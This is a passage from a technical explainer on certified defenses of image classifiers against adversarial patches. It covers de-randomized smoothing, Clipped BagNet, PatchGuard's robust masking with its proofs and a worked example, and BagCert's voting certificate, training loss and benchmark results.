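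To certify against a larger patch, the defender recalculates k and applies the new threshold to the same votes, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, the best column width barely changed with patch size, and Levine and Feizi conclude that one trained model can serve for a broad range of patches.

### Small squares against wide strips

When Xiang's group ran both defenses on ImageNet against a 2% patch, de-randomized smoothing certified 14.0% of images and Clipped BagNet 7.1%, even though Clipped BagNet had the higher clean accuracy and a patch of that size reaches only 5.3% of BagNet-17's features, compared with 22% of the votes in de-randomized smoothing. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) also rates Clipped BagNet's guarantees as substantially weaker. Clipped BagNet is much faster, however. Xiang's group measured 12 milliseconds per image for an undefended BagNet-17,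 about the same as for ResNet-50, and 388 for the strip-based model used in de-randomized smoothing.

The comparison depends not only on the proportion of corrupted features but also on the lead that the remaining features supply, and strips do better on the lead. A strip of 25 by 299 pixels shows 8.4% of the picture, while a BagNet field of 17 by 17 pixels covers 0.6% of a 224 by 224 image. Levine and Feizi also train the base classifier to name the object from each strip alone. BagNet is trained only to get the average over all fields right, so a few very high scores can determine the prediction, and clipping removes much of their weight.

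## May 2020 to 2021: PatchGuard masks the most suspicious window

Clipping limits the local scores at every position, including the hundreds that a patch cannot reach. Instead of limiting high scores, Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard finds the window of the feature map with the most evidence for each class, deletes it, and adds up the remaining scores for that class. An attacker can raise a wrong class's scores only inside one window, and the higher those scores are, the more likely the defense is to delete them.

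The rule is called robust masking, and it is part of a wider framework called PatchGuard. Xiang and colleagues posted the first version of the PatchGuard paper in May 2020, revised it four times through March 2021, and published it that August at the USENIX Security Symposium.

### From a patch to a corrupted window

PatchGuard combines a network with small receptive fields and a rule for secure aggregation, and either part can be replaced with another of its kind. The small receptive fields let the defender work with a grid of local scores instead of pixels. An attacker has overwritten one window of this grid with arbitrary numbers. The defender can calculate the window's size from the window formula but doesn't know its location, and has to find the label that the untouched scores support.

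Robust statistics deals with this kind of problem, where an unknown part of the data is wrong. Xiang and colleagues list some of its tools as possible aggregation rules, including the median and the truncated mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. They also mention differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a result. In the first version of the paper, they report that robust masking did much better than clipping or the median.

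The median is probably weak because a BagNet often recognises the right class at only a minority of positions, so the median position may hold little evidence for any class. The median also does not use the fact that the corrupted scores are adjacent, which is why robust masking can remove all of them by deleting one window.

### The rule step by step

Robust masking processes each class separately:

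1. Take the class's local scores and set every negative score to zero.
2. Add up the class evidence inside every possible window and find the window with the highest sum.
3. Divide that sum by the class's evidence over the whole map. If this share exceeds a threshold T between 0 and 1, delete the window's evidence.
4. Add up the evidence that is left. This is the class's total.

The defense then returns the class with the highest total. By default T is 0, so the defense masks the strongest window for every class that has any evidence, whether or not the image contains a patch.

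Setting negative scores to zero protects the true class. Otherwise an attacker could give it a score of −1,000 at one position, and deleting the class's strongest window would not remove that score. Negative scores contribute little to correct predictions, so the step lowered BagNet-17's clean accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.5% on ImageNette and from 85.4% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10.

PatchGuard's masking rule needs no upper limit on the scores, so the few strong positions that BagNet relies on keep their full weight unless they fall inside the masked window. Masking adds little computation, about 4.5 milliseconds per image for BagNet-17 in tests by Xiang and colleagues.

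In the first version of the paper, the defense found the strongest window for the predicted class only, deleted that window for all classes, and classified the image again. The later version treats each class separately, which simplifies the proof because the limit on one class's total no longer depends on which window another class loses.

### The most a wrong class can reach

Fix one position for the patch and let P be the window of local features that it can affect. Let t be the evidence for some wrong class outside P. The patch cannot change t. Inside P the attacker can create any amount of evidence, which we can call e. The lemma at the centre of PatchGuard states that, after masking, the class's total is at most

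t / (1 − T)

Let M be the window that the defense deletes and d the evidence inside it. The total after deletion is t + e − d. Because M is the strongest window on the map, d is at least e. There are four possible cases.

- **M is exactly P.** The defense deletes all the evidence that the attacker created and nothing else. Then d = e, and the total is t.
- **M does not overlap P.** The attacker's evidence survives, but the defense has deleted at least as much untouched evidence for the same class. Since d ≥ e, the total is at most t.
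- **M overlaps part of P.** Let a be the evidence in M outside P, b the evidence in the overlap, and c the evidence in P outside M. Then e = b + c and d = a + b, so d ≥ e means that a ≥ c. The total is t + (b + c) − (a + b) = t + c − a, which is again at most t.
- **The defense deletes nothing.** This happens only if no window's share exceeds T. The share of P is e/(t + e), so e/(t + e) ≤ T, which rearranges to e ≤ T·t/(1 − T). The total is t + e, and therefore at most t/(1 − T).

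The limit t/(1 − T) is at least t, so it holds in all four cases. With T = 0 the limit is t, so a wrong class ends up with no more evidence than it already had outside the patch's window, however much the attacker creates. With T = 0.5 the limit is 2t, because an attacker can avoid deletion by keeping the window's share of the class's evidence at one half.

### The least the true class can keep

The attacker can also lower the true class's total. The patch can erase all of that class's evidence inside P, and the defense may then delete a window of untouched evidence as well. Let t now be the true class's evidence outside P, and let m be the largest amount of this evidence that any single window contains. The true class keeps at least

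t − m

This is because any window the defense might delete holds at most m outside P. Its part inside P holds only evidence that the attacker left or put there, so deleting that evidence cannot reduce the total below what remains outside P. In the worst case, the attacker sets the evidence in P to zero and the defense deletes the strongest remaining window.

The full certification procedure combines the two limits:

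1. Run robust masking on the clean image. If the label is wrong, stop without a certificate.
2. For every window P that a patch could affect, calculate the least total of the true class and the greatest total of every other class.
3. Certify the image if the true class's least total is higher than every other class's greatest total at every P.

Xiang and colleagues prove that no patch within the size limit can change the label of an image that passes. The proof holds for any attack method because it allows any scores inside P.

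With T = 0, an attacker who could write any scores into P could push the true class down to its limit and a wrong class up to its limit at the same time, so the calculation is exact for such an attacker. A real attacker controls pixels and may not be able to set the scores independently, because neighbouring receptive fields share pixels and may also contain parts of the original image. Some images that fail the test may therefore still be safe.

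The paper's pseudocode has a flaw when T is above 0. It subtracts m only if the strongest remaining window holds more than a fraction T of the true class's remaining evidence. Suppose T = 0.5, windows have length 2, and the true class has evidence 3 at each of four positions, two on each side of P. The strongest remaining window holds 6 of 12, which is not more than half, so the pseudocode subtracts nothing and takes 12 as the least total.

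But the attacker can add evidence of 8 for the true class at the edge of P. The window containing that position and its untouched neighbour then holds 11 of the true class's total evidence of 20. The defense deletes that window, leaving the true class with only 9. Subtracting m at every threshold repairs the proof. The flaw doesn't affect the main results because they use T = 0.

### A worked example

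Take a feature map with a single row of six positions, a patch that can affect two adjacent positions, and T = 0. On the clean image the evidence is

- true class: 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 3
- wrong class: 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1

The true class's strongest window covers positions 2 and 3 and sums to 8, so masking it leaves 21 − 8 = 13. For the wrong class, masking positions 1 and 2 leaves 6 − 3 = 3. The clean prediction is correct by a margin of 10.

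Suppose the patch affects positions 2 and 3. The true class has 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 13 outside those positions. Its strongest remaining window, at positions 5 and 6, sums to 7, so at least 13 − 7 = 6 remains after masking. The wrong class has 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 outside the patch's window and can end with at most 4, so the margin is 2. The same calculation for all five patch positions gives the following results.

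| Positions affected | True-class evidence outside (t) | Strongest remaining window (m) | True class keeps at least | Wrong class reaches at most | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The smallest margin is 2, so the procedure certifies the image.

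A plain sum gives the true class 21 and the wrong class 6, but a single extreme value can change which class wins. If the attacker raises the wrong class's evidence at position 3 from 0 to 100, the wrong class wins with a sum of 106. Robust masking deletes the wrong class's evidence at positions 2 and 3, which reduces its total to 4.

Clipping alone would not certify this image either. Suppose the defender caps all scores at 5, the highest value on the clean image. The window test for clipped scores then requires a lead of more than 2 × 5 = 10 across the untouched positions. The leads for the five patch positions are 11, 9, 9, 11 and 10, so the test fails at three of them. Clipping leaves the attacker's scores of 5 in the sum, whereas robust masking deletes either those scores or at least as much other evidence for the same class.

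### Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing as special cases

Xiang and colleagues present the earlier defenses Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing as special cases of PatchGuard with T = 1. At that setting, no window's share can exceed the threshold, so the defense deletes nothing and adds up all the scores. Clipped BagNet adds logits clipped with the tanh function. De-randomized smoothing counts votes from strips of the image, which is the same as adding scores of 0 and 1.

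This is true of the predictions but not of the certificates. With T = 1, the lemma's limit t/(1 − T) would require division by zero, so robust masking provides no certificate. The older defenses have their own proofs, which rely on their scores being bounded. The claim is therefore mainly that the defenses share a design, small receptive fields followed by secure aggregation. Xiang and Mittal make the claim in this broad sense in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where they count eight defenses as instances of PatchGuard, including BagCert and two based on vision transformers.

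Xiang and colleagues attribute their advantage over de-randomized smoothing to its certificate, which ignores where the votes lie. They illustrate this with eleven votes in a row, where R is a vote for the right class and W a vote for a wrong one:

R R W R R W R R W R R

The patch can affect three adjacent votes. The right class leads 8 to 3, but the total test requires a lead of more than 6, so de-randomized smoothing does not certify the image. Any three adjacent positions contain one W, so the attacker can change only two R votes, and the right class still wins 6 to 5. Robust masking certifies the image because the right class has six votes outside any patch window and the mask can remove at most two of them, while the wrong class can have at most two.

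The window test would also certify this image, because the lead over the untouched positions is 6 − 2 = 4 and the test requires more than 3. In this example the benefit comes from tracking where the votes are, which does not require deleting any.

The experiments also suggest that masking adds little when the scores are votes. On ImageNette, plain vote counting certified 82.3%, 79.1% and 75.7% of images against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. Masking the votes of the same type of strip-based network raised these figures to only 82.5%, 79.4% and 76.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gain against a 2.4% patch was 0.6 percentage points.

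Masking helps BagNet much more than it helps defenses that count votes. Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, while a conventionally trained BagNet-17 with robust masking certified 13.3%. A vote is at most 1, so an attacker gains little from any one position even without a mask. BagNet's logits are unbounded unless the defender clips them, and clipping lowers accuracy.

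### Setting the threshold

The threshold T was meant to keep the defense from deleting parts of clean images. With a high T, the defense acts only when one window holds an unusually large share of a class's evidence. To measure the downside, Xiang and colleagues varied T for BagNet-17 on ImageNette with a 2% patch.

| T | Limit for a wrong class | Clean images on which the detector reports a window | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
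|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | 100% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.25t | 22.9% | 94.2% | 79.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.67t | 0.7% | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.5t | 0.05% | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| 0.8 | 5t | 0% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 | none | 0% | 95.5% | 0% |

The best setting in this test is T = 0, at which the defense masks every image without trying to tell attacked images from clean ones. Clean accuracy is then only 0.5 points lower than with no masking. Certified accuracy falls quickly as T rises, because a wrong class can gain more evidence without triggering the mask. The certified figures for T between 0 and 1 may be slightly too high because of the flaw in the pseudocode.

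Constant masking reduces accuracy very little, evidently because most ImageNette photographs contain enough evidence for the correct class in several places. In a separate experiment, the researchers slid a window over BagNet-17's feature map, deleted the evidence for all classes inside it, and recorded the prediction at every position. With 6-by-6 windows, the size needed for a 2% patch, average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.9% without deletion. At least one window led to a wrong prediction for 7.3% of the images, but the network already misclassified 4.1% without any mask.

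Masking hurts predictions more on CIFAR-10. The model misclassified 14.6% of images without a mask and 27.0% for at least one position of a 6 by 6 mask window. Xiang and colleagues see this sensitivity as one reason BagNet defenses do worse on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy is lower at T = 0.2 than at 0 or 0.4. The same dip appears on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 80.5% at T = 0.2 and 85.1% at 0.4. This is probably because a low but positive threshold can mask a window for one class and not for another. A true class whose evidence is concentrated on one object loses its strongest window, while a wrong class with the same amount of evidence spread thinly loses nothing. At T = 0 both lose a window, and at high thresholds neither does.

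The first version of the paper also breaks down why images failed to get a certificate under its earlier form of the rule, counting each image under the first problem the procedure found. At T = 0, the undefended network misclassified 4.8% of the images. Another 6.7% failed because the defense might delete a window that only partly overlapped the patch's window, and 2.8% because it might delete one somewhere else. At T = 0.6, 52.4% failed because an attack could succeed without triggering any deletion.

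### Logits, confidences and votes

Robust masking can use logits, votes, or confidences. Softmax calculates the confidences from the logits at each position, as positive numbers that add up to 1. The best choice differs between the two types of network, as the ImageNette results for a 2% patch show.

| Certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets | Logits | Confidences | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
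| BagNet-17 with masking | 86.7% (95.0%) | 77.9% (87.9%) | 74.1% (85.8%) |
| Strip-based network with masking | 68.9% (92.1%) | 79.9% (92.1%) | 79.4% (91.8%) |

Xiang and colleagues attribute this to training. BagNet trains on the average of its logits, so that average is informative even if many individual positions favour a wrong class. Converting the logits to confidences or votes gives every position the same weight and lowers even clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Training BagNet on averaged confidences or votes did not produce a good model either.

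The strip-based network trains on single strips, so each strip's vote is reliable on its own. Using logits instead of confidences hardly affects its clean accuracy but lowers its certified accuracy by about 11 points. This suggests that a few strips have much higher logits than the rest. The certificate assumes that the true class loses the evidence in both the patch's window and its strongest remaining window. If those two windows hold most of the evidence, too little is left to certify the prediction.

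The difference is larger on CIFAR-10. Against a 2.4% patch, BagNet-17 had a certified accuracy of 47.3% with logits and 34.6% with votes, while the strip-based network had 39.0% with logits and 57.7% with confidences. The best choice of score therefore depends on how the network was trained.

### Masks larger than the patch

The defender has to set the window size before knowing the patch size, and will often choose a window that is too large. The guarantee still holds for a patch smaller than the window was set for, but the defender can certify more images by taking the patch's actual size into account.

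Let P again be the window that the patch can affect, and let the mask now be larger than P. Among all mask positions that cover P completely, take the one with the most evidence for a given wrong class. Let g be that class's untouched evidence inside this mask position but outside P. The tighter lemma states that the class's total is at most

(t − g) / (1 − T)

The proof follows the same four cases. The mask position that covers P holds evidence e + g, so the strongest window on the map holds at least e + g. If the defense deletes a window, the total is at most t + e − (e + g) = t − g. If it deletes nothing, then (e + g)/(t + e) ≤ T, which gives e ≤ (T·t − g)/(1 − T) and a total of at most (t − g)/(1 − T). When the mask is the same size as P, g is 0 and these bounds reduce to those in the original lemma.

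In the six-position example, suppose the mask still covers two positions but the patch can affect only position 3. The wrong class has evidence totaling 6 outside position 3. A mask over positions 2 and 3 would cover the patch and 2 of that total, so the class can reach at most 4. The true class has 16 outside position 3, and its strongest remaining window holds 7, so it keeps at least 9. The margin is therefore 5, and it is no smaller when the patch is at any of the other five positions. The original calculation for patches that affect two positions guaranteed a margin of only 2.

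Xiang and colleagues tested masks of different sizes with BagNet-17 on ImageNette.

| Mask sized for | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% patch | 95.2% | 89.0% | – | – |
| 2% patch | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | – |
| 3% patch | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 4.5% patch | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

With a mask sized for a 3% patch, the original lemma certifies 83.0% of images whatever the actual patch size, while the tighter version certifies 87.1% against a 1% patch. On this dataset, a mask built for a patch 4.5 times as large as the real one lowers certified accuracy by only 3 points compared with a mask of the right size.

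An oversized mask reduces certified accuracy more on CIFAR-10. Against a patch covering 0.4% of the pixels, certified accuracy was 63.8% with a mask sized for that patch and 52.8% with one sized for a 6.2% patch. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

The defender also needs an estimate of the patch's shape, because a long thin patch requires a long thin mask. With BagNet-17, a 48 by 48 pixel patch can affect 8 × 8 = 64 features, while a 16 by 144 patch of the same area can affect 4 × 20 = 80. In tests with nine shapes of roughly this area, certified accuracy on ImageNette ranged from 78.0% to 80.7%. Each test used a mask that matched the shape, so these figures do not measure accuracy when the defender guesses the shape wrongly.

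A patch of 96 by 96 pixels covers 18% of an ImageNette image and can affect 196 of BagNet-17's 676 features. Xiang and colleagues still certified 50.7% of images against it, with 91.1% clean accuracy. They point out that a patch this large can hide the whole object, in which case no classifier could be expected to recognise it. At 192 by 192 pixels, the patch can affect every feature, so masking leaves no reliable features and the prediction is only a guess.

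### Training with a mask over the strongest window

The certificate requires the true class to win even after it loses the evidence in the patch's window and in its own strongest remaining window. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because BagNet can concentrate its evidence in one part of an object if that part is enough to get the right label.

Xiang and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training. After training BagNet in the usual way, they trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a 6 by 6 mask over the window that held the most evidence for the true class. To reduce its errors under this mask, the network has to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. The researchers call this provable adversarial training because the mask imitates a step of the certification procedure. This training requires no simulated patches.

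The following results are for BagNet-17 with robust masking, against a 2% patch on ImageNet and ImageNette and a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10.

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, conventional training | 54.4% | 93.9% | 82.6% |
| Clean accuracy, masked training | 54.6% | 95.0% | 83.9% |
| Certified accuracy, conventional training | 13.3% | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Certified accuracy, masked training | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |

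Certified accuracy on ImageNet almost doubled. Clean accuracy did not fall, and its small rises may partly reflect the additional epochs. The first version of the paper, which lacked this training stage, reported 14.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for the same patch size. The later change to masking each class separately therefore cannot explain the jump to 26.0%, and most of the gain came from training.

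The method does not work with the strip-based network. Finding the true class's strongest window requires the local scores at all positions, but the strip-based network trains on only some of the strips at a time for speed.

Even after masked training, fewer than half of the ImageNet images that the defense classified correctly received a certificate. Often a single similar class prevents certification. The procedure can also count the wrong classes whose highest possible total exceeds the true class's lowest possible total. If there is at most one, the true class is guaranteed to stay in the top two. Against a 2% patch, the true class was guaranteed to stay first for 26.0% of ImageNet images, in the top two for 43.8%, and in the top five for 52.9%. Many of the 1,000 classes are similar to one another, such as breeds of dog, so another class often has almost as much evidence as the true class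 in the same parts of the image, and losing two windows is enough to reverse their order.

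## 2021: BagCert tightens the certificate and trains for it

PatchGuard's masked training imitates one step of the proof, but it only adjusts a BagNet that has already gone through ordinary training. In 2021, Metzen and Yatsura of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence presented BagCert, a defense that trains for the certificate from the start. They argue that self-driving cars and robots need a fallback component that provably resists patches, runs fast and still classifies ordinary images well.

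### Votes from a single pass

BagCert combines a BagNet-style network, which processes all positions in one pass, with the voting used in de-randomized smoothing. Each position in the final feature map gives every class a score of 0 or 1, so it can vote for several classes or none.

The CIFAR-10 version has one 3 by 3 layer followed by eight blocks of layers, all with stride 1, so its map has 32 by 32 positions, one for each pixel. Each block with kernel size 3 widens the receptive field by two pixels, and the other blocks have kernel size 1. Metzen and Yatsura used one to five blocks of size 3, which gave receptive fields of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 pixels. In the network with a 7-pixel field, a 5 by 5 patch can affect (5 + 7 − 1)² = 121 of the 1,024 positions, or 11.8%. In de-randomized smoothing, the same patch can affect 25% of the votes, both with the best image blocks and with the best columns.

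The ImageNet version of BagCert shrinks the image by a factor of four, which gives a feature map of 56 by 56 positions. With a 17-pixel receptive field, a 32-pixel patch can affect a 12 by 12 window, or 4.6% of the map. BagNet-17 has the same receptive field size but a stride of 8, and the same patch can affect 5.3% of its features.

### The worst-case map

An aggregation rule turns the network's votes for each class into a total, and the class with the highest total wins. The proof requires only that this rule be monotone, meaning that an additional vote for a class can never lower that class's total.

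A plain sum is monotone, and so is a sum that gives more weight to the centre of the image. Robust masking is monotone if its threshold T is 0, because a class's total is then the smallest sum that remains after deleting any one window, which adding a vote cannot reduce. With a higher threshold, adding a vote can reduce the total. Suppose T is 0.5, windows have length 3, and a class has votes at positions 1, 2, 7 and 8 of a row. No window holds more than half of the four votes, so the defense deletes nothing and the total is 4. If the class gains a vote at position 3, the first window holds three of the five votes, so the defense deletes those three and the total falls to 2.

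For a monotone rule, the defender can find the worst possible attack without searching for it:

1. Choose a location for the patch and list the positions whose receptive fields overlap it.
2. Leave the votes at all other positions as they are.
3. At the listed positions, set the vote for the true class to 0 and the vote for every other class to 1.
4. Apply the aggregation rule to this worst-case map and check that the true class still has the highest total.

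If the true class wins in the worst-case map, no patch at this location can change the label. A real patch can only change votes at the listed positions, and it can't push them below 0 or above 1. At every position, the true class's vote is therefore at least as high as in the worst-case map, and no other class's vote is higher than it is there. Because the rule is monotone, the same holds for the totals. An image is certified if it passes this test at every location.

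The list of positions depends only on the kernel sizes and strides, so it stays valid whatever weights the network learns. Metzen and Yatsura call their limits of 0 and 1 trivial and suggest that interval bound propagation, the method behind the first patch certificate, could narrow them. The trivial limits, however, need no further passes through the network.

### From the general condition to the older test

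With a plain sum, the general condition becomes the window test for votes, which requires the true class's lead over each rival at the untouched positions to exceed k for every patch location. The two conditions are equivalent for sums, so using the window test does not weaken the certificate.

Every image that passes Levine and Feizi's total test also passes the window test, but some images pass only the window test. The total test's threshold of 2k allows for a window in which every position votes for the true class and none for the rival, even if the image has no such window. The total test also uses the largest k for every location, although a patch at the border may affect fewer positions.

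On Xiang and colleagues' row of eleven votes, where a patch can change any three neighbours, the total test fails but the window test and robust masking both succeed:

R R W R R W R R W R R

With T = 0, robust masking certifies every image that passes the window test on the same votes. Masking cancels a gain of k votes for the wrong class and removes at most k votes from the right class, because a window has only k positions. Metzen and Yatsura used plain sums in their experiments and suggested trying masking in future work.

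### Checking every location cheaply

The window test needs a separate sum for each patch location, while the total test needs a single comparison for each rival. Running totals remove most of this extra cost. In the row of eleven votes, count each R as 1 and each W as −1 and add them up from the left:

1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5

The sum of positions 4 to 6 is the running total at position 6 minus the running total at position 3, or 2 − 1 = 1. The lead outside those positions is 5 − 1 = 4. Finding the sum takes one subtraction however long the window is.

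A summed-area table does this in two dimensions. Each entry holds the sum of all values above and to the left of a position, including the position itself. The defender can then compute the sum over any rectangle from four entries. They start with the entry at the rectangle's lower right corner, subtract the totals for everything above the rectangle and everything to its left, and add back the part subtracted twice.

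On a CIFAR-10 image, a 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible locations. Summing the 121 positions in each location's window one by one would take about 95,000 additions for each rival class. A summed-area table reduces this to roughly 4,400, including the additions needed to build the table. Metzen and Yatsura found no noticeable increase in certification time when they switched to the window test.

The shortcut depends on the affected positions forming a rectangle, as they do for rectangular patches and ordinary kernels. If a defender wants to cover many irregular shapes, the window test can become too slow. The total test is still usable because it needs only the size of the largest affected region.

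### Turning the certificate into a loss

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training images. The standard loss is lower when the network is more confident in the right class. Metzen and Yatsura instead derived their loss from the total test.

Let D be the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, counted over the whole map. Against a patch that affects k positions, the test fails if D ≤ 2k. The most direct loss would be 1 when the test fails and 0 when it passes, but the defender would have to fix k before training, and the network would learn to resist patches of that size only.

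The researchers therefore averaged over patch sizes. They assumed that k is equally likely to take any value from 0 up to a limit K. If D lies between 0 and 2K, the test succeeds for values of k below D/2 and fails for the rest. The share of failures is

average loss = 1 − min(D, 2K)/(2K)

For example, with K = 256 and a lead of D = 300, the test succeeds for every k below 150 and fails for the other 106 values, so the average loss is about 0.41. Once the lead reaches 512, the loss stays at zero.

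Leaving out the constants and dividing by the number of positions n gives the loss that BagCert minimises:

loss = −min(D/n, M), with M = 2K/n

This is a margin loss, which rewards a classifier for widening its lead up to a set margin M. Here, M is twice the share of the map that the largest patch in training could affect.

The formula differs from the true average only in how it treats misclassified images. For these, D is negative and the test fails for every k, so the average stays at 1 however far behind the right class is. The formula keeps rising as that gap grows, which helps training because a flat loss would provide no gradient for correcting the error.

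Metzen and Yatsura tried margins of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on CIFAR-10. With a 7-pixel field, a margin of 0.25 corresponds to K = 128 and covers patches up to 5 by 5 pixels, which affect 121 positions. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to K = 256, exactly the number of positions a 10 by 10 patch can affect. With a margin of 1, training rewards the network until every position votes for the right class and none for its strongest rival. Smaller margins generally gave higher clean accuracy.

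BagCert trains with a loss based on the looser of the two tests but certifies with the tighter one. Training therefore rewards a large lead but, unlike PatchGuard's masked training, doesn't encourage the network to spread that lead over the image.

### Training through a step

BagCert produces its votes with a step function, which turns a negative logit into 0 and any other logit into 1. Like clipping in Clipped BagNet, this limits the influence of each position, which can contribute at most one vote to a class. But training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. A small change in a logit almost never changes a vote, so the gradient of the step function is zero nearly everywhere and training would not change the weights.

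BagCert solves this by applying the real step when it classifies an image, but computing gradients during training as if the step were the logistic sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0, about 0.1 at a logit of 2 and less than 0.01 at a logit of 5. Training therefore changes mainly the logits close to the threshold, where a vote can still flip. The sigmoid doesn't affect the certificate, which uses only the votes from the real step.

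Metzen and Yatsura also tried replacing the step function with a sigmoid or a softmax, training each version five times. All five runs with the step function reached high clean and certified accuracy. With the sigmoid, one run came close to that accuracy and the other four collapsed to random guessing. The softmax, whose scores must add up to 1 at each position, gave stable but lower accuracy. They explain that a small, ambiguous region should be free to vote for several classes or for none.

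On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, training tended to settle early on a network that gave nearly the same votes at every position whatever the image showed. To counter this, Metzen and Yatsura added a one-hot penalty to the loss, equal to the second-highest class total minus the highest, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0 when two classes tie for first place and −1 when one class has every vote. It pushes the network to concentrate its votes on one class, whether or not that class is correct, so training relies on the margin loss to make it the correct one. They set the penalty to zero on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

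BagCert still requires choosing settings, mainly the receptive field and the margin. But unlike Clipped BagNet, it applies the voting threshold while the network learns its logits.

### Results

The best CIFAR-10 model, with a 7-pixel receptive field and a margin of 0.5, reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches. On ImageNet, a model with a 17-pixel receptive field and a margin of 0.25 reached 22.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image.

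The tighter test accounts for part of these figures. With the same model, it raised certified accuracy by roughly 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. It doesn't change clean accuracy, because it affects only which predictions can be certified.

Under the total test, BagCert's CIFAR-10 models achieved almost the same combinations of clean and certified accuracy as block smoothing. Metzen and Yatsura found this surprising because the networks and training are so different. They suspect that both methods are close to the best that the total test allows, but this is a guess based on two similar curves. The comparison suggests that BagCert's higher certified accuracy came from the proof. The window test would also work for block smoothing's votes.

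BagCert's advantage over block smoothing is clearer in speed. Certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took BagCert 39.0 to 48.5 seconds on one GPU, depending on the receptive field, while block smoothing took 788 seconds. BagCert was faster despite its larger networks, which have 28 to 66 million weights according to Metzen and Yatsura's conference slides, compared with 11 million for block smoothing. Column smoothing was faster than both, at 28 seconds. BagCert took about 7 minutes to process all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

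Metzen and Yatsura's comparison with PatchGuard needs correcting because it uses results from the May 2020 preprint, which the final version revised. On ImageNet, PatchGuard's best certified accuracy against a 2% patch was 17.7% in the preprint, but in the final version it reaches 26.0% with BagNet-17, higher than BagCert's 22.9%. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of PatchGuard's strip-based network fell from 61.3% in the preprint to 57.7% in the final version.

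| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (5×5 patch) | ImageNet, certified (2% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized smoothing, columns | 83.8% | 57.6% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17, final version | 83.9% | 47.3% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard, strips, final version | 84.6% | 57.7% | – |
| BagCert | 86% | 60% | 22.9% |

BagCert has the highest accuracy in both CIFAR-10 columns. On that dataset, training for votes overcame the weakness of small receptive fields seen in PatchGuard's BagNet.

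PatchGuard's lead on ImageNet may come partly from its network, BagNet-17, which is based on ResNet-50 and starts from weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. BagCert's ImageNet network has only eight blocks, and Metzen and Yatsura trained it for 60 epochs. PatchGuard also adds up logits, so positions with strong evidence count for more than those with weak evidence, whereas BagCert counts each as one vote.

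Both ImageNet figures were soon out of date. In August 2021, *PatchCleanser* reported 62.1% certified accuracy for a 2% patch, with 83.9% clean accuracy.

### Real attacks on BagCert

The worst-case map assumes that a patch can set every vote in its window. Metzen and Yatsura tested how close an actual 5 by 5 patch comes to this on CIFAR-10. Optimising a patch at all 784 locations would have taken too long, so they used the certificate to choose one location and rival class for each image. They chose the pair with the smallest lead over the rival, counting only the untouched positions, then optimised the patch there for 100 steps.

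The patches usually flipped the votes in the inner part of the window but flipped those near its border much less often. At the border, the patch covers only the edge of a position's receptive field, where Luo's group had found that pixels have little influence. The proof therefore assumes the attacker can flip some votes that this attack rarely flipped.

This border is wider for larger receptive fields, so accuracy under attack was best with somewhat larger fields than certified accuracy was. The two measures were not closely related across the models, so the model with the best certificate may not be the one that best resists this attack. A stronger attack might change that ranking.

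### Patches that are not square

A proof for a square patch covers only the shapes that fit inside that square. A strip 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has slightly less area than a 5 by 5 patch, but the smallest square around it has 576 pixels, more than half of a CIFAR-10 image. For a practical certificate against the strip, the defender has to count the features that the strip itself can affect.

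Metzen and Yatsura tested the same trained models against 24-pixel patches of various shapes. BagCert with a 7-pixel field and a margin of 0.5 certified at least 40% of the images for every shape. Column smoothing did well against some shapes but certified nearly 0% of the images for patches of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels.

The window formula explains the collapse. The following counts are for BagCert with a 7-pixel field and for columns four pixels wide, the width that worked best for Levine and Feizi.

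| Patch, width × height | Columns affected, of 32 | Lead that column smoothing needs | BagCert positions affected, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24×1 | 27 | more than 54 | 210 |
| 12×2 | 15 | more than 30 | 144 |
| 6×4 | 9 | more than 18 | 120 |
| 4×6 | 7 | more than 14 | 120 |
| 1×24 | 4 | more than 8 | 210 |

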